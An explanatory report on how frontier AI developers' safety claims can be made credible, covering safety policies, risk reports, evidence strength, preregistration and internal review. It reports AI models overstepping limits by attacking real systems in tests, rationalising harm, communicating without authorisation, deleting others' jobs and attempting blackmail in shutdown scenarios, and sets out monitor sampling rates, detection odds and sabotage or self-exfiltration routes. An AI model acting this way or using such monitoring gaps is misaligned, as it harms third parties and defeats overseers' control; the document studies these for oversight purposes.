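# Making AI developers' safety commitments credible: evidence, internal critics, dissent and competition

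## Why is a developer's word about safety not enough?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each company tests its own models for dangerous abilities, chooses the safeguards and decides whether to release each model. It tells the public that the model is safe enough, and often promises to add protections, delay or stop if a later one is not. Governments, customers and rival companies have to decide how much of this to believe.

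A developer's word about safety is not enough, even if nobody is lying, because the developer holds nearly all of the evidence and benefits when it is read favourably. A careless company can also publish much the same statements as a careful one.

### The documents developers publish

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise to test, protect, disclose, delay or stop under stated conditions. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and eventually from 15. One of the eight was to report publicly on models' capabilities and safety (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The first round covered only models more powerful than the best then available.

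Later commitments often take an "if-then" form, which the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, explained in a 2024 primer. If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. In the primer's main example, the model can guide a malicious amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store it securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

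Companies collect such promises in frontier safety policies, their published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve of these policies. Nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Some are worded much more firmly than others. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rules out deploying a model with "High" capabilities until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. Meta's framework promises to stop development if a model reaches a critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mixes firm promises with goals that it describes as not hard commitments.

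Developers use two kinds of document to report what they have done. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. The April 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Developers also publish periodic risk reports, in which they make a case for how much risk their models and practices pose together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated February, and the company's policy calls for a new report every three to six months.

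A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and defence industries routinely write safety cases, and in some fields a regulator must be satisfied with the argument before it grants a safety certificate. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes a common format, which consists of a claim about the system, the evidence, and an explicit argument linking the two. The nearest thing to a safety case from a frontier developer may be *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It argues that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 carried a very low, but not negligible, risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that stem from aims or habits the developer did not intend.

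### What outsiders cannot see

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found that they disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the finished models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. xAI, which was new to the index, scored 14. Some of the fall in the average may be because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies between the two editions. But they also found companies withholding information that they had published a year earlier.

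Developers publish many test results, but they are hard to judge. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for others to repeat a test. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it was capable or because it had already seen the answers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

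Some models never reach the public. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, August 2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model, apparently more powerful than its top model, Mythos, which it did not plan to release. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic mentioned it in its own risk report. The company's policy requires an internal model to appear in a risk report once Anthropic determines that it could pose significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than models in earlier reports, so disclosure depends on the company's own judgement.

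Failed safeguards can be just as hard to spot from outside. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Someone testing the public product could hardly have noticed, and the source was again the company's own risk report.

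A developer can also be wrong about its own safety, so any check on its word has to catch honest mistakes as well as deceit. In 2026 several Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, draws on the company's own account of these incidents. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If Anthropic had assured the public in June that its tests were properly contained, it would have been sincere but wrong.

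Much of the secrecy has a legitimate reason. Anthropic's policy allows it to cut text from the public version of a report to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or someone's privacy. In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) cut text that would have made misuse easier or revealed commercially sensitive information. But the public cannot see the removed text, so it cannot tell whether a particular cut hides instructions for misuse or a weak argument.

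Governments are often not much better placed to check a developer's safety claims. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address general-purpose models at all. Aviation regulators, by contrast, have the authority to conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology.

### Why a developer has reason to sound safe

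Safety work takes time and money, and bad news drives customers away. Anthropic concedes in its policy that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) describes how such pressures discourage companies from reporting accidents. A company that reports one damages its own reputation and looks more dangerous than rivals that stay quiet. Every developer might prefer that all of them report accidents, but each still has reason to keep silent.

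The transparency scores are consistent with this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. IBM scored 95, so much fuller disclosure is possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners has a reason to cut them too. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage, lead author of both the 2020 and the 2026 reports, makes the same argument about governments as well as companies. He expects distrust and corner-cutting to prevail without compelling evidence that AI development is benign.

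Developers do face some pressure to keep their word about safety. A visible disaster would hurt sales, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But both pressures depend on someone finding out when a developer's public account is wrong.

### Cheap statements, costly signals and checkable claims

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender loses nothing by sending it, is not bound by it, and the message cannot be verified. "We take safety extremely seriously" is cheap talk. It may well be true, and cheap talk can be useful between parties who want the same thing, but a company that profits from being believed will say it whether or not it is true.

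A costly signal is harder to fake. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defined costly signals in a 2023 brief as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to follow through. The brief sorts them by when the cost falls:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for instance by building large testing facilities.
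- Installment costs fall due later, as with a promise of continuing verification.
- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can earn them back over time. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is one example.

An expensive signal of safety separates careful developers from reckless ones only if it is more expensive for the reckless ones. A 244-page system card takes a lot of work, but a reckless company could pay for the same work. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from general release looks more informative, because the company gave up sales that a reckless one would have wanted. But Anthropic still gave selected partners access, and a developer might hold back a model for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

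In 2020, AI companies were publishing ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. A report that year by Brundage and 58 colleagues was the first systematic statement of this problem for AI. Its central proposal was that developers should instead make "verifiable claims" that outsiders could test, meaning statements precise enough to be proved false and open to evidence about how likely they are to be true. The report is now a historical document, since it grew out of a 2019 workshop and appeared more than three years before the first frontier safety policy.

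"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" lists typical claims that developers make, some much easier to check than others. An auditor could check "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" against the protocols themselves. It is much harder to say what would refute a promise to act in line with society's interests. The paper compares trusting AI developers with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, norms and institutions rather than the manufacturer's publicity. It also concedes that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification without outside oversight would not be enough.

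An honest company may lose little by making a claim that others can check, but a dishonest one stands to lose when somebody checks it. The checker needs access to the relevant information, and Brundage and colleagues argued in 2026 that publication alone cannot provide it, because many of the details are properly confidential. They also judged that the most demanding audits, which could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

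### How much should a statement change a reader's mind?

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between weak and strong evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be "sound", meaning its safeguards are adequate, or "unsound", meaning they are not.

Suppose half of developers are sound, and that 95% of sound developers and 90% of unsound ones would issue a reassuring statement. Out of 200 developers, 185 would make the statement, and 95 of those would be sound. Reading the statement should therefore raise a reader's confidence that the developer is sound from 50% to about 51%.

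Next, suppose the developer passes a review that 90% of sound developers and 30% of unsound ones would pass. Of the same 200 developers, 120 would pass and 90 of those are sound, so confidence that this developer is sound rises from 50% to 75%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a sound developer is to produce it as an unsound one. Multiplying the odds that the developer is sound by this ratio gives the updated odds. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, for the statement and 90/30, or 3, for the review. Even if reassuring statements were independent of each other, it would take about twenty to match the one review, and statements from the same press office are not independent.

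| What the reader learns | Sound developers | Unsound developers | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the statement | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Does not make it | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Passes the review | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Fails the review | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 12.5% |
| Passes at least one of three reviews, and publishes only a pass | 99.9% | 65.7% | 1.5 | 60% |

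The last row assumes three independent, equally strict reviewers. An unsound developer that can keep trying and hide its failures will get a pass about two times in three. Each review is as good as before, but a published pass is much weaker evidence that the developer is sound.

A review is also weak evidence of safety unless a company can fail it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, METR did not think the February 2026 report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. This was a criticism of the argument, and the risk may still have been very low. There are too few reviews of this kind to estimate pass rates, but any mechanism for making safety commitments credible can be judged by how much harder it is for an unsound developer than for a sound one to produce the evidence.

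### The mechanisms

Published evidence lets outsiders examine the grounds for a safety claim and, where there is enough detail, test them.

In adversarial internal review, a company assigns staff to find flaws in its own safety argument, as Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team did for the 2025 pilot report. Someone who does this to a document before publication could be called a "red-team editor", though this does not appear to be an established job at any frontier developer.

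Structured dissent gives employees a formal way to record disagreement, get an answer and be protected from reprisal.

In an external review, an organisation outside the company checks the safety argument, often with access to unpublished material. Some reviews use an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee.

Separating safety from competition means that a developer states the total risk its systems pose (the absolute risk) before arguing about how much they add to the risk from other developers' systems (the marginal risk).

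## What evidence should stand behind a public safety claim?

A developer that calls its models safe should publish enough for a sceptical reader to retrace its reasoning. The reader needs to know exactly what the developer claims, how it reached that claim from its test results, and what result would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic's risk reports cover much of this in detail but are weakest on the last point. Other developers seldom do much better there, because few of them define in advance what would count as failing.

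### From claim to evidence

A developer can supply every part of a safety case and still leave out whatever points the other way. A fuller method therefore also asks for rival explanations, a result that would refute the claim, and an account of what the developer has withheld. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a new model gives amateurs no significant help with building a biological weapon. It would go through six steps:

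1. State the claim precisely. The developer names the version of the model, says whether its safeguards were switched on, and says what the amateur would otherwise have used, such as a search engine.
2. Set out the reasoning. Volunteers with the model did no better on a harmless stand-in task than volunteers without it, and the stand-in is difficult in the same ways as the real thing. Writing this down shows that the second half is an assumption.
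3. Give the evidence, including the size of the trial and any unwelcome results. If the model really raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, a trial with 20 people in each group would miss the effect more often than not.
4. Consider rival explanations. The volunteers may have been bad at using the model, or the model may have recognised a test and held back.
5. Say what would refute the claim, for instance a group with the model completing a third more of the steps than the group without it.
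6. Disclose what is missing. The test protocol may be too dangerous to publish, but the developer can say that it has cut it, why, and who has seen the full version.

The fifth step has to come before the test, because a developer who has seen the results can nearly always interpret them as a pass.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, requires each risk report to describe the company's models and practices as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. For each threat, Anthropic must present its test results and safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

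| Step | What the policy requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An assessment of the remaining absolute risk from each threat, and of the risk overall | What words such as "low" mean |
| Reasoning | The reasoning behind each assessment | How closely each conclusion must follow from the argument |
| Evidence | Test results for every covered model, and a discussion of how well the safeguards work | Which tests to run |
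| Rival explanations | "Significant effort" on investigating the case for risk, and internal feedback on weaknesses | Whether the public sees that feedback |
| Refutation | A discussion of whether a model has crossed a risk threshold | Which result would change a rating |
| Withheld material | Disclosure of every cut | How much explanation to give |

Whenever a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. Each report must also list the safety goals the company missed and review decisions made since the last report to use risky new models internally. These duties make it easier to hold Anthropic to its descriptions, because a claim about monitoring in one report may have to be corrected in the next.

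The rules on redaction are looser. Anthropic may cut text for reasons beyond those its policy lists. It must disclose that each cut exists and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general. At least 200 employees receive the full report. Under the policy, a report is "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic must commission an external review of such a report only if it also covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at the company, asks for one.

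*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, gives two examples of this. Anthropic disclosed that there were simple ways to disable its internal monitoring, but described them only in the unredacted version, to keep the details out of search engines and future models' training data. It also listed ten controls that protect its models from theft and said it had cut the caveats on six of them, without identifying the six. Readers learn more from this than if Anthropic had cut the caveats silently, but they cannot tell whether the missing caveats are trivial or serious.

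Someone with the full text can judge whether the cuts are appropriate. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic asked both its own Stress-Testing Team and METR to do this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the August report when they examined it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

### What other developers publish

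*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that risk reports go further than system cards but still rely largely on self-reporting.

System cards can still show how a developer got from its tests to a decision. In July 2025 OpenAI published a card for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which triggered stronger safeguards. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Google's 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattack skills but not the critical level. In both cases readers can see what the company decided and roughly how sure it was. Neither card assesses the combined risk from all of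 the company's models and internal practices.

Developers also publish reports after something has gone wrong. On August 26, OpenAI released a full technical report on its July 2026 security incident. According to the Office of Rep. Casar, OpenAI acknowledged in the report that an internal team had seen its models communicating without authorisation in late May, and that nobody had escalated it. A company that wanted only to look careful would have had reason to leave that out.

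### How the August 2026 report reaches a rating

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is 186 pages long. Its longest argument concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with wide access inside an organisation might sabotage work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, plant weaknesses in code, or copy itself out of the company's control.

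The argument starts from a formula, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a long commentary on the document, sets out claim by claim. The total risk is a sum over several types of misalignment, and each type contributes

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

One type is misalignment that Anthropic already knows about. The other two are severe and undiscovered. "Pervasive" misalignment shows up across a broad range of situations, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss.

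Anthropic then makes eight claims, most of which give a rough value for part of the formula. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low (claim 2), that undiscovered pervasive misalignment is very unlikely (claim 3), and that the expected harm from undiscovered context-dependent misalignment is low (claim 4). It thinks safeguards would probably stop known or context-dependent misalignment from causing catastrophic harm (claim 5), but is less confident that they would stop pervasive misalignment from doing so (claim 6). Claim 7 is that the list of eight routes is sufficient, and claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

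Nearly all of the argument depends on claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving signs. The evidence is that they do badly on tests of hidden reasoning and of disguising their actions. If they are much better at these than they appear, the absence of bad behaviour in testing is weak evidence about whether they are misaligned, and the monitoring is less likely to catch them. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that many of the other claims would then fail too.

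An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that, if claim 1 is true, there is a 1% chance of pervasive misalignment and safeguards would miss 30% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.3% of what a catastrophe would cause. If claim 1 is false, suppose the figures are 20% and 90%, which gives 18%. A reader who is 90% sure of claim 1 should then expect 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 18%, or about 2.1%. That is about seven times the 0.3% expected if claim 1 is true, and most of it comes from the 10% chance that claim 1 is false. So the evidence for claim 1 deserves more scrutiny than the evidence for any other claim.

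Anthropic does discuss rival explanations. In a section on limitations, it concedes that its models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, that new abilities might appear suddenly in larger models, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. According to Mowshowitz, the review raised the concern that a company that knows what its tests measure may end up training its models to do well on them.

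Mowshowitz accepts several of the conclusions but finds some of the support for them weak. He disagrees with claim 6, because pervasive misalignment that had escaped detection would probably have escaped the safeguards too. On claim 7, he argues that dealing with eight listed threats proves little when the company prepared its defences for those eight. A fairer test would use threats the defenders had not anticipated.

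### How much does the monitoring see?

Claim 5 relies partly on Anthropic's argument that a model would have to try many times to cause this kind of harm, so the company's monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. The strength of that argument depends on how much of the traffic the monitoring covers.

The security blog lists the monitoring rates from the report. A simpler monitor checks all of the model's output from common agent tools, which let a model carry out long tasks on its own. A fuller monitor, which also sees what the model was asked to do, checks 25% of the consequential actions in common coding tools and 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools. A second stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 cases a week to human reviewers.

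If each attempt has the same independent chance of being sampled, then at a sampling rate of 0.2% the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is sampled is 1 − 0.998ⁿ. That is 2% for ten attempts, 18% for a hundred, and one half for about 350. At a sampling rate of 25%, the chance for ten attempts is 94%. The argument that repeated attempts would eventually be sampled is therefore strong in some parts of the company and very weak in others. According to the blog, the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

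Monitoring can also sample an attempt without recognising it. Anthropic later tested new monitors on three of the incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the case involving Mythos 5, because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

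### Why "very low" became "low"

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic called the corresponding threat "Sabotage" and rated the risk very low. In August it raised the rating to low and, The Next Web reported, attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added that its own arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but it had raised the rating because it was less certain.

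The security blog cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as the main reason. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, AI agents took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and an OpenAI model took a few. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published its report.

Raising the rating before all the evidence was available was cautious, and a company interested only in looking safe would be unlikely to have volunteered it. But it also means the final rating did not follow from the eight claims. Outsiders can't tell how much more uncertainty would have led to "moderate", or what evidence would bring the rating back down. Mowshowitz points out the more basic problem that the total could not have been very low in the first place, because claim 8 rates one part of it as low.

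Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at low, but with less confidence than before. Axios quoted the company's explanation that its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements in its models. A reader who saw only the rating would not have known that part of the evidence for it had weakened.

### A claim that outran its evidence

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. A setup mistake had connected the tests to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). On this account, the models attacked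 real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation.

The evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly described the internet as simulated. This is consistent with a sincere mistake, but also with a model reasoning its way towards whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. A better test setup would fix the first problem but not the second.

Within two weeks, twenty-two members of Congress pointed out this gap in a letter of August 10 (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They noted that the published support seemed to consist of the models' statements about themselves, and cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that a model's stated reasoning often leaves out what actually drives its behaviour. They asked whether the company had run any other analysis, such as examining the models' internal activity or rerunning the incidents under changed conditions,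 and, if not, why the transcripts alone were enough.

Anthropic replied on August 24 that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", as quoted by Mowshowitz. It also acknowledged that Mythos 5 correctly saw that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then convinced itself that they were not. On September 2, Rep. Casar's office complained that the reply mentioned follow-up experiments but gave very little information about their results.

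Anthropic had already begun to change its account. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a week after the reply, blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The full assessment, published on September 9, judged the behaviour misaligned and conceded that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Mowshowitz writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

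In the September assessment, Anthropic tried to separate the two explanations. In one experiment, it restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident and edited the evidence the model saw. A model that was sincerely mistaken should stop once the signs of a real environment become clearer. Mythos 5 became more willing to admit that it might be doing real harm, but its actions did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the task history. They were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident, which suggests that the surrounding task had biased its reading. Anthropic also looked at the model's internal activity, but that evidence was weak.

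The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that the internet was real, but this may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the reruns. Even a better single explanation than the one the company chose would have been too simple to cover all of the incidents.

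Some of the August letter was right. Anthropic still found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, and it maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But the evidence did not support treating the misconfiguration as the best explanation of the models' conduct. Anthropic would have had nothing to retract if it had written that its models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, that this conclusion rested on the models' own statements, and that it was still testing the alternative.

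Anthropic did this in the August risk report when it described a different incident. An AI agent had deleted many computing jobs, some of which apparently were not its own. Anthropic said it believed the agent had made a mistake, but that it could not confirm this because there was no monitoring record to check.

### How hard did Anthropic look?

A statement that there were three incidents implies that the search for them was thorough. Anthropic had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it gave the work to an AI agent. The agent missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude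 Opus 4.6. The oldest intrusion had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months, not the three that the company's earlier account implied.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

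This is far better evidence than the first scan, and finding the known incidents again was a useful check, but there were only four of them. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and one that caught 80% would do so about 41% of the time. The result therefore makes a very poor search unlikely, but is quite compatible with one that misses one incident in five. Even this conclusion assumes that the known incidents are typical, and they may have been easier to spot than most. Anthropic could measure the miss rate more directly by planting a few hundred artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

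### What happens when researchers commit in advance

Medicine and psychology have longer experience with people who judge their own tests. One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record what they will measure, and often how they will analyse it, before they see the results.

In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for preventing or treating cardiovascular disease. The trials dated from 1970 to 2012 and were funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Around 2000, researchers began to register such trials on a public website and declare the main outcome beforehand. After that, a team whose treatment failed to reduce deaths could no longer claim that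 it had meant to study another outcome, such as blood pressure, all along.

The comparison cannot prove that registration caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found that the use of placebos had not changed and that industry co-funding made no difference, which removes two other explanations. But ordinary heart care also improved over those decades, which left less room for a new drug to help, and earlier researchers may already have found the most effective treatments.

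In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports and in 96% of a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Here, too, the groups differed in other ways. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. More than half of the registered reports were attempts to replicate earlier studies, but replications explain little of the gap, because the figure was still only 50% among the reports testing something new.

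Well-meaning experts report much more favourable results when they can choose the measure of success afterwards. That lesson applies to AI, but these numbers do not. The scientists were looking for an effect, and flexible methods helped them find one. A developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find nothing, and the easiest way to find nothing is to test badly. Registering a pass mark would not help much if the testers then gave the model poor instructions or too little time. The developer would also have to register which tools the model gets, how many attempts it gets, and the smallest effect the test could detect.

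### Do developers fix their pass marks?

Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests it will use to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe, and admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more definite. A model crosses it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double its previous rate and automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, if a year's progress used to be equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, double the rate would mean an 81-fold increase. But these criteria describe outcomes in the world, and Anthropic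 still has to judge whether any set of test scores amounts to one of them. Small choices matter in such judgements. METR (2026) found, for example, that Anthropic, in its February report, had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

Developers can also change the thresholds. In the August report, Anthropic listed changes to its definitions for automated research and novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz says he no longer takes such thresholds literally. He would expect a company to rewrite a threshold or find another way around it if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act on an obvious danger that fell just short. He does not want thresholds to be permanent, since a company that can never relax a rule has a reason to make it weak from the start. But he thinks developers should need much better grounds than they do now for changing one while a release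 is pending.

Other developers differ in how much they specify. Google's early-warning thresholds are meant to trigger a closer look before a model becomes dangerous. Meta's 2025 framework defines its thresholds by the catastrophic scenarios a model would make possible, which leaves the company to decide what test results would show that. xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical limits, including that a model should lie in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, a test that pressures models to say things they do not believe. An outsider can check that limit against a published score, but it is very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of its answers would pass. Setting a limit early prevents a developer from moving it later, but someone still has to judge whether the limit is adequate.

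A developer can set pass marks before it sees its test results. Anthropic is right that nobody can specify next year's tests today, because tests go out of date within months as models improve. But by the week before it runs a set of tests, a developer knows what they are. It could then write down which scores would change its rating and how hard its testers will try, give a dated copy to an outside body, and publish that record with the results.

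## Who inside an AI company challenges its safety claims before release?

Frontier developers employ people to attack their models, and Anthropic also has a team that challenges the company's written safety arguments. Under the developers' published rules, these critics can't block a release themselves and have to persuade senior executives, whom the board can sometimes overrule.

Internal findings have stopped at least one major release, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company cancelled in September 2026 after its own tests went badly. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI sometimes listens to its testers, but much weaker evidence about the models it did release.

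### Attacking the model, attacking the argument and checking the rules

"Internal safety review" can mean any of these jobs, and a company may do one of them well while neglecting the others.

Some testers challenge a company's safety claims by trying to make its model do something harmful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes testing for misuse, in which a "red team" plays a malicious outside user and the company sees how far it gets. Other testers look for misalignment. For its audit of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic used well over a dozen kinds of behavioural test, and people spent hundreds of hours interacting with the model. They found, among other things, that in extreme invented scenarios it would occasionally try to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Testers usually work in a company's safety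 or security teams and answer to the managers there, and a bad result stops a release only if somebody with authority acts on it.

Critics of the written argument ask whether its conclusion follows from the test results. The Google DeepMind paper describes one method, the alignment stress test, in which a red team tries to show that an assumption in the company's safety plan is false. Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audits this way, by training three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data, and checking whether the audits exposed them. Even a perfect score would show only that the audits catch blatant saboteurs, and a safety argument may also depend on catching subtle ones.

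A critic can challenge some safety claims just by reading them carefully. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic described an automated monitor that checked 10% of the edits and commands its coding agent made for most employees. In one test, the monitor recognised half of a set of subtle attacks. A critic could multiply these figures to estimate that, if a model ended a session with one harmful command, the monitor had a 5% chance of catching it. The monitor was more likely to detect commands earlier in a session, because it read everything up to the action it sampled.

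The critic might also notice that the test used a threshold that raised alarms more readily than the one the company used in practice. The test threshold would have flagged about 50 in every 50,000 harmless actions, while the threshold for human review flagged roughly ten actions in 50,000. The detection rate in practice may therefore have been below 5%. This shows how little reassurance the monitoring could provide on its own, but it doesn't refute the report, since Anthropic conceded that its evidence was less reassuring about one-off actions.

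Auditors compare the company's conduct with its rules. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy, and roughly once a year it commissions an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the main procedures. The outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it with a badly reasoned risk report. But an auditor may catch failures that the other critics miss. For example, an auditor who compared the settings for contractors' conversations with the company's description of its safeguards could have found that the bioweapon filters were missing.

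### What did the critics of the pilot report achieve?

Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report of October 2025 is the clearest public example of a developer's staff reviewing its safety argument. Samuel Bowman and three colleagues wrote the report. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, from the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, wrote a separate review, which Anthropic published alongside it.

The argument under review changed a good deal during drafting. Bowman (2025) recalls in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had been interested in making three largely independent arguments: the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, it was not inclined to attempt it, and the company would stop it if it tried. If one argument failed, the others would still hold.

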